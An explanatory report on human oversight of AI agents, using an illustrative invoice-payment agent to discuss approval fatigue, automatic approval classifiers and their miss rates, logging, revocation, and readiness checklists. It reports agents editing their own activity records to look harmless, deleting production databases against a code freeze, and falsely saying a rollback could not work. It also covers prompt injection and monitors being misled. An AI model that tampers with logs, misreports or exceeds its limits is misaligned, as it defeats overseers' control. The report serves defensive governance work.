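A company can also have people approve larger units of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit and then showing the user all the changes together. The invoice agent could prepare the day's 20 payments and show them on one page before sending any. A clerk would then notice two payments to the same supplier more easily than if they appeared in separate prompts an hour apart.

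### Handing back the screen

Some computer-using agents hand control to the user for sensitive steps. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in 2025, asked its user to take over when a page needed a password or card details. The invoice agent could likewise fill in the payment form and leave a clerk to press "Pay".

If the clerk took over, they would see the real form instead of a summary, and the agent would never handle the password. But the clerk would have to be at the computer and might not have followed the earlier steps. Taking over only for the login protects the password but leaves the session that follows unprotected.

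*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested supervision modelled on Operator's watch mode, in which a person can watch the agent, override it and let it resume. The test websites contained 16 kinds of dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Supervision helped agents avoid these designs, but the person and agent together still fell for some of them. Supervising also narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load. The agents tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current agent would be fooled, but the findings about supervisors should stay relevant for longer.

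### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They may disagree with plans more often than they find commands dangerous, but they usually have to read a plan to disagree with it.

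Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In a much smaller sample, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully.

Anthropic also commissioned a controlled experiment from a research vendor, which had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

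The experiment may overstate the problem because the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was about to replace manual approval. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. A clerk who approves all 60 of the invoice agent's requests would pass the 50-prompt mark every day, while the manager would see only two requests.

Asking people for approval less often doesn't eliminate automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't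 fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

Time spent on a task was a better sign than confidence that a participant had caught the defect. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught it and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. A visible failure also made them more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they are a reason to be careful about relying on review afterwards. The company could test its own reviewers by adding a few known errors to a practice batch of payments.

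### How much autonomy do users grant?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but someone who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes.

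The study also covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It estimated that 73% of their tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. A person was involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Claude classified the calls individually, without seeing the customers' whole systems. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic made automatic approval the default.

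### How automatic approval works

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
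2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. This is a language model that first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning in writing.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

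The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and withholds the results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always trace where a value came from. If it checked the invoice agent's payments, it might be unable to determine whether an account number came from the supplier's record or from a doctored document.

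OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

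Unlike Anthropic's classifier, the OpenAI reviewer can read tool results, which give it more context but also expose it to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds an exception for computer use, under which Codex's requests for access to on-screen applications still go to the user.

### Misses and needless stops

An automatic check can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one. Suppose a company's agents take N actions a day, a share h of them harmful. If the check misses a share m of the harmful actions and blocks a share f of the harmless ones, then on average:

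missed harmful actions a day = N × h × m

needless stops a day = N × (1 − h) × f

The table assumes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten (one in 1,000) are harmful. The daily volume and the share of harmful actions are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own. The miss and false-alarm rates are published figures.

| Check | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Missed a day | Needless stops a day |
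|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's own tests | 17% | 0.4% | 1.7 | 40 |
| Auto mode, quick answer only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.7 | 849 |
| Auto mode, a separate stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% | 8.1 | 1,978 |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | 9.7% | At most 0.07% | 1.0 | At most 7 |
| Anthropic's paid testers | 86.4% | Not reported | 8.6 | Unknown |

The first two rows show that the written reasoning prevents about 809 needless stops a day but lets through one more harmful action. With these numbers, auto mode would still block about 40 harmless actions along with eight harmful ones, so a person asked to judge every stop would find a real danger in only one out of six. Letting Claude try another approach before asking spares the user most of those questions.

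The 17% is based on only 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted, so it could easily be several points too high or too low. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, auto mode missed 5.7%. OpenAI's 9.7% also comes from artificial cases, and its tests differ from Anthropic's, so the table can't show which product is safer.

The stress test, described in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave a much worse result. It used 128 scenarios based on jobs such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The testers varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Of the 253 resulting actions, 93 never reached the classifier because the earlier rules had already let them through. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did examine.

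Those scenarios focus on cases where it is unclear what the user has permitted, which is where Anthropic says its classifier is weakest. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A company whose staff give vague instructions should expect more than 17% of harmful actions to get past the classifier.

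### Is a program better than a tired reviewer?

Anthropic's experiment strongly supports using a program to approve actions. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, because testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

Data from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

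The main objection to using a model as the approver is that it may share the agent's errors. Anthropic's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is closely related to the models it checks. If both models read "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history, the classifier won't catch the mistake. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier keeps the agent from persuading it, but can't remove a misunderstanding that both models learned in training.

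Anthropic's 17% already includes some of this effect, because Claude actually attempted those 52 actions. The commands in the experiment with paid testers were planted, so they provide less evidence of errors the agent and the classifier share. That is a reason to give the 17% more weight than the experiment's 11% miss rate, despite its small sample.

The comparison also depends on how careful the human reviewer is. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since testers had misled it into approving commands.

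For the invoice agent, the fixed policy rule described earlier is better at approving payments than a model or a tired clerk. The company should use the rule to approve payments of up to £2,000, send the two larger ones to a manager, and have a clerk review the day's payments the next morning. A model-based check is more useful for agents whose work is too varied for a fixed rule.

### What the EU AI Act requires

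Some companies will also have a legal duty to provide human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A provider could combine automatic approval with monitoring and a stop button if that made oversight effective. The article requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems, with some exceptions.

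Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, have their own duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior clerk who isn't allowed to stop the agent wouldn't have the necessary authority.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent has to meet the high-risk requirements if it counts as a high-risk system. It can count as one if its use is listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which includes recruitment, credit scoring of individuals and evaluating workers' performance. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent is probably outside it. An agent that rated the work of the company's clerks would probably be covered.

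These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

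## How is an agent recorded, stopped and its damage repaired?

Suppose Hartley Paper says it never received the £1,840 for invoice 2041, although the accounting system lists the invoice as paid. Somebody has to find out whether the agent sent the money, which account it went to and who authorised the payment. (All figures in the invoice example are illustrative.)

### What must the record contain?

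OpenAI recommends keeping evidence that connects the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect. For this payment, the record might look like this:

```
Started by:  clerk 14; task 318, "pay approved invoices"; 4 December, 09:02
Agent:       invoice agent, run 77; model that answered; harness version
Approval:    manager 3 approved invoice 2041 on 2 December
Request:     submit_payment, £1,840.00, Hartley Paper, account ...7702
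Decision:    allowed at 09:14 under version 12 of the payment rule
Result:      accounting system accepted it, reference P-9921
Effect:      invoice 2041 now marked paid; bank sent £1,840.00 at 14:30
```

The record needs to name both the clerk, who set the agent to work, and the manager, who approved the invoice. It also needs the version of the payment rule the agent was using, because the company may have changed the rule by the time anyone investigates. It should include the model's name because a supplier may switch to an older model partway through a task. OpenAI suggests adding an agent bill of materials, which lists the software an agent is built from. This would help an investigator check whether a faulty or tampered component was running that day.

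The last three lines are separate so that an investigator can tell whether an unsafe attempt was blocked by a control or went through. If the log contained only requests, a blocked payment of £6,500 would look the same as a completed one.

This evidence is spread across several programs. According to OpenAI, the gateway that checks requests can show what the agent attempted and with what authority. The machine's logs show the state of the agent's software, and the harness has the best evidence of what the action was for and which credentials it used. In the invoice example, the evidence of what the action changed is in the accounting system and at the bank. An investigator can join these records only if they share an identifier, such as the task number.

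The task number also makes it possible to identify both the agent and the clerk who set it to work when a system records only one of them. The accounting system may record only the clerk if the agent uses the clerk's login, or only the agent if it has its own identity, an arrangement Microsoft's documentation also describes.

The agent must not be able to change the record. In the AI Security Institute's tests, one agent edited the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The company should therefore send log entries to a separate system where the agent's account can't edit or delete them.

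Many organisations couldn't produce a record like this. In the Illumio survey, as Zorz reports, 84% of respondents claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility without being able to audit everything. Some may have counted a list of running agents as visibility. The 49% is also self-reported, and nobody asked respondents to trace an actual payment.

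### Function logs and screenshots

The function-calling agent makes three calls for each payment, or 60 a day. If each log entry takes up one kilobyte, a month's log is about 1.2 megabytes. The computer-using agent performs about seven actions for each payment. It takes a screenshot at the start and another after each action, or 160 a day. At 500 kilobytes each, the screenshots take up 1.6 gigabytes a month.

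Storing 1.6 gigabytes costs very little, but searching it could be slow. Searching a year of the function log takes seconds, but looking through the year's 38,400 screenshots at five seconds each would take 53 hours. Software that reads text from images would speed this up, though it might misread a digit in an account number.

Screenshots also collect information that nobody needs. A picture of the payment page may include other suppliers' bank details or a message that popped up. Keystroke logs can contain passwords the agent typed. Function logs can hold private data too, but developers can remove a named field before saving the entry, which is easier than finding private information in a picture.

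OpenAI warns that prompts and other context can create privacy obligations. It advises companies to keep the references and decisions needed for a review and to minimise the rest. The invoice company could keep the text record for as long as its accounting rules require, and keep only the screenshots taken just before and after each click on "Pay". That would cut the number of screenshots from 160 a day to 40.

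Investigators may use another agent to read the logs, but OpenAI warns that this can leak data. The logs may also contain the attacker's hidden instructions, so the investigating agent should not be able to make payments or send messages outside the company.

The company has to check its bank statement to confirm that invoice 2041 was paid, because neither kind of log proves that money moved. The statement will show whether £1,840 left and which account received it. A recorded click shows that the harness clicked, and a screenshot with the words "Payment sent" shows what the page displayed. A function's result is somewhat better evidence because it comes from the accounting system with a reference number, but the bank may still reject the payment that afternoon.

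### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

If the company finds that the agent is misbehaving, it has to stop the task and revoke the agent's credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because stopping a task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

Suppose the company hasn't yet added the checks described earlier. The agent has obtained wrong account numbers and uses a scheduling service that sends one payment every ten minutes.

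| Time | What happens | Wrong payments sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent gives the service 12 payments and a token that is valid until 18:00 | 0 |
| 10:10 | The service sends the first payment | 1 |
| 10:15 | A clerk notices the mistake and stops the agent | 1 |
| 10:20 to 10:40 | The service sends three more payments | 4 |
| 10:45 | An engineer revokes the token | 4 |
| 10:50 | The accounting system refuses the next payment | 4 |

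The clerk acted within five minutes of the first wrong payment, but three more went out because the service no longer needed the agent to send them. A credential that expired after five minutes would have prevented this, although a service that sends payments over two hours needs one that lasts longer. The revocation at 10:50 worked only because the accounting system checked whether the token was still valid. Some systems accept a token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it.

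If the company revokes the token without stopping the agent, the agent keeps running and may try to work around the refusal, perhaps by using a browser that is still signed in. It also keeps any data it has already read. If the agent works on a screen, changing the clerk's password may not sign out an open browser session, so the company has to end the session as well.

Stopping an agent can also leave a job half finished. If the agent has paid an invoice but not yet marked it as paid, the next run may pay it again. Before restarting the agent, someone should compare the bank's list of payments with the accounting system's.

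OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority that will solve the problem, then checking that work passed to other services has stopped. In the example, revoking only the payment token would leave the agent able to answer questions about invoices. If nobody yet knows what went wrong, revoking everything would be safer.

The delay from 10:15 to 10:45 was a staffing problem, because the clerk could stop the agent but had to find an engineer to revoke the token. Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, told Zorz that the security chief should be responsible for the limits on an agent, including how quickly it can be stopped, while the business leader who approved its use is responsible for the outcome. For the invoice company, that could mean giving accounts staff one button that stops the agent and revokes the token.

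OpenAI limits automatic responses to narrow containment steps that the company has approved in advance, such as suspending one payment token. It leaves judgment about serious or unclear incidents to people.

### Reducing access during a task

A company may want something milder than a full stop when an agent looks suspicious but has done nothing clearly wrong. Microsoft announced controls for this on 19 October 2026, in a post by its vice president for identity, Abdo (2026), *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*. The controls have three parts, which EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) describes:

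- **Dynamic Permissions** gives an agent access for one assignment and only for as long as the assignment lasts. The agent can't receive authority that the employee behind it lacks.
- **Dynamic Agent Risk** continually assesses the agent's behaviour, using signals from its identity, data, devices, cloud services and networks.
- **Dynamic Conditional Access** uses that assessment to narrow the agent's access or require a person's approval while the task is running.

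According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), an agent's risk score rises when its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. The company might first stop the agent from changing data but still let it read data. It could also limit which data and network paths the agent can use, end temporary access early, or hold high-impact actions for approval. EconoTimes reports that the company could isolate or stop the agent at the highest levels of risk.

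If the invoice agent began looking up suppliers with no payments due, its score might rise and it would lose the power to pay. It could still prepare the day's list for a clerk. If an attacker might be controlling the agent, the company should also restrict its network access, since an agent with only read access can still leak data.

These controls also depend on noticing the drift in time. If an agent behaves normally until it makes one bad payment, the system gets no warning, so the payment caps are still needed.

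Few companies can use the full set yet. In October, Digital Matters, citing the news site GeekWire, reported that the controls were in private preview and cost $99 per user per month as part of Microsoft's E7 package. An add-on combined with another Microsoft security product costs less.

By 17 November, part of the system had appeared in Microsoft's administration pages. The security specialist Bradley (2026) tried it and found that it didn't support many types of resource, as described in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*. For some applications, it displayed only "Unable to check". Before relying on the system, a company would have to confirm that it works with the company's accounting software.

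The preview does let an administrator list pairs of roles that no identity may hold together, which suits the invoice company. Bradley's example is an agent that both creates invoices and approves payments. Such an agent could create a false invoice and then approve its payment, which is why accountants have long given these jobs to different people.

### Two deleted databases

Reducing an agent's access gradually doesn't help when a single command does all the damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin described the episode in public posts as it unfolded.

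Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's authority to change the live database, but it still had the access to do so. The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and no separate control blocked the command. Lemkin discovered the deletion while working with the agent, which confirmed it when he asked.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the database. He tried one anyway, and it recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases.

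Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost a production database in early 2026 and published an account of it. He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing the ones it manages.

Grigorev had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one, so Terraform began creating duplicates of systems that already existed. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates. When he then supplied the old files, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. The agent then ran Terraform's command to delete everything listed in the state file.

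Here the agent did have authority to delete, but only the duplicates. Its access also covered the real platform, and no one reviewed the list before the command ran. Grigorev noticed when the course website stopped working. The database and its automatic backups had disappeared, but Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, set up backups that Terraform doesn't control, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

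These cases show that recovery can depend on a copy outside the agent's reach, or on a feature that its owner hasn't tested. They can't show how often agents delete databases or how often the loss is permanent, because both men chose to publicise what happened and both got their data back.

### Repairing the damage

A backup helps only if the agent's account can't delete it and the company has practised restoring it. Even then, restoring last night's copy of the supplier records would remove every change staff made today, so the company would need a log of those changes to enter them again. It would also need to check restored payment records against the bank, because invoices paid today would reappear as unpaid.

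Staging a change avoids some of this work. The invoice agent could place its payments in a queue that the accounting system sends at 16:00, giving a clerk several hours to remove a wrong one. But this delays payments, and an invoice due that day might miss the bank's deadline if the clerk finds a problem late. Staging also requires someone to check the queue.

Some operations can be designed to be easy to reverse. For instance, the accounting system can mark a supplier as inactive instead of deleting its record. It can also save the old value whenever someone edits a field, so that staff can restore Hartley Paper's account number without changing anything else. This works best for mistakes inside the company's own systems, where nobody else has yet relied on the wrong value.

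Once money has left the company's account, the company needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the first, such as getting a refund from the supplier or cancelling a renewed subscription. Both need the other party's cooperation, and cancelling may incur a fee. An agent shouldn't take a compensating action automatically after an error, because the first payment may still be going through and a second mistake would make the accounts harder to correct.

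None of these methods can retract a leaked price list or an email that a supplier has already read, or recover money that a fraudster has withdrawn and spent. They also can't undo a late payment or a day-long website outage, though the company can apologise for the delay or compensate customers for the outage.

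## What do readiness checklists ask for?

The invoice company has given its agent payment limits, a restricted account, a log and a way to stop it. Before the agent pays real suppliers, somebody should confirm that these controls are in place. A readiness checklist provides the questions for that check. Some checklists also include readiness gates, which are conditions that a company must show evidence of meeting before it releases an agent or gives it more authority.

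Companies, industry groups and governments have published several readiness checklists, along with related guidance. None of the main ones is legally binding on a private company, although laws may still apply to what its agent does.

### OpenAI's seven items

OpenAI's security guide ends with a one-page checklist for chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security. It helps them decide which agents are ready for production or wider use. The right-hand column of the table shows what the invoice company might offer in answer. (All figures in the invoice example are illustrative.)

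| OpenAI's item | The invoice company's answer |
|---|---|
| Know your agents | An inventory entry with the agent's owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take |
| Prioritise by potential impact | An estimate of the harm it could do before anyone else makes a decision, such as sending £20,000 in a day, and how hard that would be to reverse |
| Set a clear expansion gate | Before raising the £2,000 limit, a written account of likely failures and abuses, what could influence the agent, and which actions need approval |
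| Keep authority scoped to the task | Access only to what the day's payments require, for as long as they take, with an independent check before money moves |
| Test safeguards under realistic conditions | Results from a test invoice with hidden instructions, and from a drill in which staff stop the agent |
| Reassess meaningful changes | A new review when the agent gets a new tool, more data, more autonomy or a different machine |
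| Plan for intervention | Records of who authorised a payment, what the agent did and what changed, plus a way to stop unsafe work |

Some items can be read in more than one way. OpenAI asks for an independent check before an agent sends funds, but doesn't say whether a person must do it. The invoice company could reasonably count its fixed payment rule as that check, since the rule runs outside the model. A stricter reader might want a manager to release every payment.

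The checklist doesn't specify any documents or pass marks, but elsewhere in the guide OpenAI expects tests to show each control working at the point where it takes effect. The guide lists eight kinds of attack or failure to test for, including prompt injection, poisoned memory and runaway execution.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a software project contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved component and turn off a security test. The agent may propose the change, but the safeguards have still worked if the project's own rules block it before it reaches production. Similarly, the invoice agent could attempt a wrong payment during a test, and the company would still pass if the accounting system blocked it.

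OpenAI calls the third item a gate, but it only requires a company to document the risks before extending an agent's authority. The guide adds that security teams should confirm that the extension has approval. It doesn't specify which findings should stop the extension or who may refuse it, so the company has to decide both. It could, for example, give the finance director a veto.

### The World Economic Forum's profile

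The World Economic Forum's playbook contains a much longer instrument, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). A profile is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow, so a company that uses the same agent for invoices and travel expenses needs two profiles. Each profile has seven sections, each with a main owner and its own evidence.

| Section | Main owner | Evidence needed for release |
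|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Deployment owner | An approved description of the agent's role and its limits |
| B. Operating context | Deployment owner, with IT and data staff | A description of the workflow, systems, types of data and jurisdictions |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Deployment owner, with risk and compliance staff | A table of permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, and an approver for each consequential one |
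| D. Controls and enforcement | Engineers | Test results for the controls in the production system |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Deployment owner, with developers and subject experts | Test results that meet the thresholds for the agent's level of risk |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Operations staff | Live monitoring, a way to report incidents and a first log entry |
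| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Governance and risk staff | Signed approvals and a review schedule |

The profile passes through three gates, the first at the end of the design phase. By then, every limit in section C must have a planned technical control, and the deployment owner and the person who accepts the risk must have approved the draft. For the ban on changing bank details, the engineers might list the agent's restricted account as the control. An instruction in the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the Forum wants controls that the company can observe and enforce outside the model.

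At the second gate, just before release, the engineers must show that the agent can't get around the controls in normal operation, and that staff can pause it and revoke its access. The test results must apply to the exact version being released, so changing the model after testing means testing again. The Forum also wants testers to account for deceptive behaviour, because an agent might act differently when it detects a test.

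The third gate applies for as long as the agent is in use. The company has to monitor the agent, hold scheduled reviews and record every important change. The company may expand the agent's authority only with new test results and new approvals.

Under this system, failing a gate does block release, and teams have to repeat earlier steps until they meet its criteria. But the company runs the gates itself, and the Forum has no power to enforce them. At a small firm, one person might own the agent, accept the risk and sign the release, which would defeat the purpose of requiring two approvals.

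Filling in seven sections also takes time from several departments. The Forum lets companies match the level of detail to the risk, so an experiment would need much less paperwork than an agent that pays suppliers.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework covers risk assessment, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

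IMDA divides the work among senior leaders, product teams, security staff and users. It recommends testing before deployment but sets no formal gate. Once the safeguards are in place, the organisation decides whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

The framework's case studies show how companies have turned such assessments into limits on authority. Dayos, a business automation company, scored each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The remaining 10%, which include security changes, are off limits to the agent.

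IMDA also covers two matters missing from OpenAI's seven items, one of which is whether human approval still works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and very fast responses may mean people are approving without reading. A low rejection rate could also mean the agent makes few mistakes.

The other is whether staff could still do the job if the agent became unavailable. IMDA warns that people may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work. The invoice company could have a clerk pay one batch a month by hand.

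### Lists of risks and official advice

OWASP (2025), the software security organisation, worked with more than 100 experts on its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which lists serious risks, such as goal hijacking and tool misuse, and explains how to reduce them. The list requires no signature and includes no release decision. It is most useful for planning tests, because a company can check whether it has at least one test for each risk that applies to its agent.

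National cyber security agencies are more cautious about where to use agents at all. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) (NCSC-NZ, *Joint Guidance*). The Australian agency's summary advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The guidance groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

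Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies also advise against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Under this advice, the invoice company should probably not let an agent send payments yet, even with good controls. Under OpenAI's checklist, which has most of the same safeguards, the company could do so after an independent check.

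The US standards agency, NIST, has not yet published its controls for agents. Its existing catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is mandatory for most federal systems and voluntary for private companies. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to adapt the catalogue to AI. A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so the project isn't limited to superhuman systems.

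NIST plans one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of 20 October, it had posted an outline only for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. *NIST AI agent standards*, a briefing by the law firm Pillsbury, notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding but that its frameworks often influence what regulators expect. Companies may therefore have to revise their checklists once NIST publishes the agent controls.

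### What the lists have in common

The three most detailed instruments cover much the same ground.

| Shared item | OpenAI's checklist | The Forum's profile | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and owner | Every pilot and production agent, with an accountable owner | One profile per deployment, with named owners | A central record of agents, each tied to a person, department or supervising agent |
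| Scope | Only the access the work needs | Tasks in and out of scope, and a category for every action | The fewest tools and least data the task needs |
| Credentials | No separate item, but access lasts only as long as needed | Access through the company's identity system, with minimum privilege | A unique identity, with permissions that expire and don't exceed the user's |
| Approval | An independent check before sensitive actions | A checkpoint and approver for each consequential event | A person's approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
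| Testing | Malicious instructions and inappropriate tool calls | Normal and high-impact cases, with thresholds | Whole workflows, repeated under realistic conditions |
| Records | Who authorised an action, what the agent did and what changed | Enough to reconstruct a consequential event from start to finish | Logs that nobody can delete |
| Stopping | Staff can stop the agent or revoke its access | Staff have tested pausing, revoking and rolling back | Procedures for taking a faulty agent offline |
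| Re-review | After a meaningful change | On a schedule and after set triggers | After set triggers, with more scrutiny for bigger changes |

The items are sensible, but this agreement on them is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three organisations didn't arrive at them independently. OpenAI cites NIST and OWASP, the Forum cites Singapore's framework, and Singapore's framework cites an earlier Forum report.

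### What a list for computer use would add

Most of these items apply to any agent. OpenAI's checklist has no questions specific to screens, and the Forum's profile covers systems, programming interfaces and tools but doesn't treat screens separately. NIST's planned controls distinguish agents by whether they work alone or in groups, not by how they act.

Singapore's framework singles out computer use because it greatly increases what an agent can access. IMDA also describes a trial it ran with two other Singapore agencies and Google. Computer-using agents checked government websites for faults, tested chatbots for safety and helped people apply for social assistance.

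Because the agent relied on screenshots, it had trouble reproducing long passages of text accurately. In the social assistance tests, it often included personal details that the application didn't need. Malicious chatbots also sometimes got it to open arbitrary web addresses. IMDA gives no failure rates, but a company could look for these problems in its own tests.

A checklist for the computer-using invoice agent would need more questions. The company can answer those below in a test copy of its accounting system.

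| Question | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Is the agent's machine separate from the staff's? | Look for clerks' files and saved logins from inside the agent's session |
| Which pages can its account open? | Sign in as the agent and try the page for editing bank details |
| Can it leave the permitted sites? | Put a link to another site in a test invoice and tell the agent to open it |
| Can the checking program tell what an action will do? | Submit a payment form by clicking "Pay", then by pressing Enter |
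| Does the program check every action in a group? | Have the agent fill in the form and click "Pay" in a single response |
| Do payment limits also apply on the screen? | Try to pay £6,500 through the form |
| Does stopping the agent end its browser session? | Stop it, then try to make a payment in the browser it was using |
| Will staff notice when the screen changes? | Move the "Pay" button and see whether anyone reviews the agent again |

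The last question matters because a supplier can redesign a page without telling its customers. A company might not think of that as a change to its agent, even though the agent's clicks could now have different effects.

### Does a ticked box mean the control works?

The main objection to checklists is that they record whether a control exists, not whether it works. The invoice company could truthfully tick "yes" for a payment limit that doesn't cover payments made through the browser, or for a stop button that leaves scheduled payments running.

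OpenAI and the Forum partly answer this objection by requiring tests, but a company can tick that box after a very easy test. One of Singapore's case studies describes a more serious one. City Developments Limited, a property company, wanted to know whether staff could use its internal agent, which answered questions about the business, to get information they weren't allowed to see.

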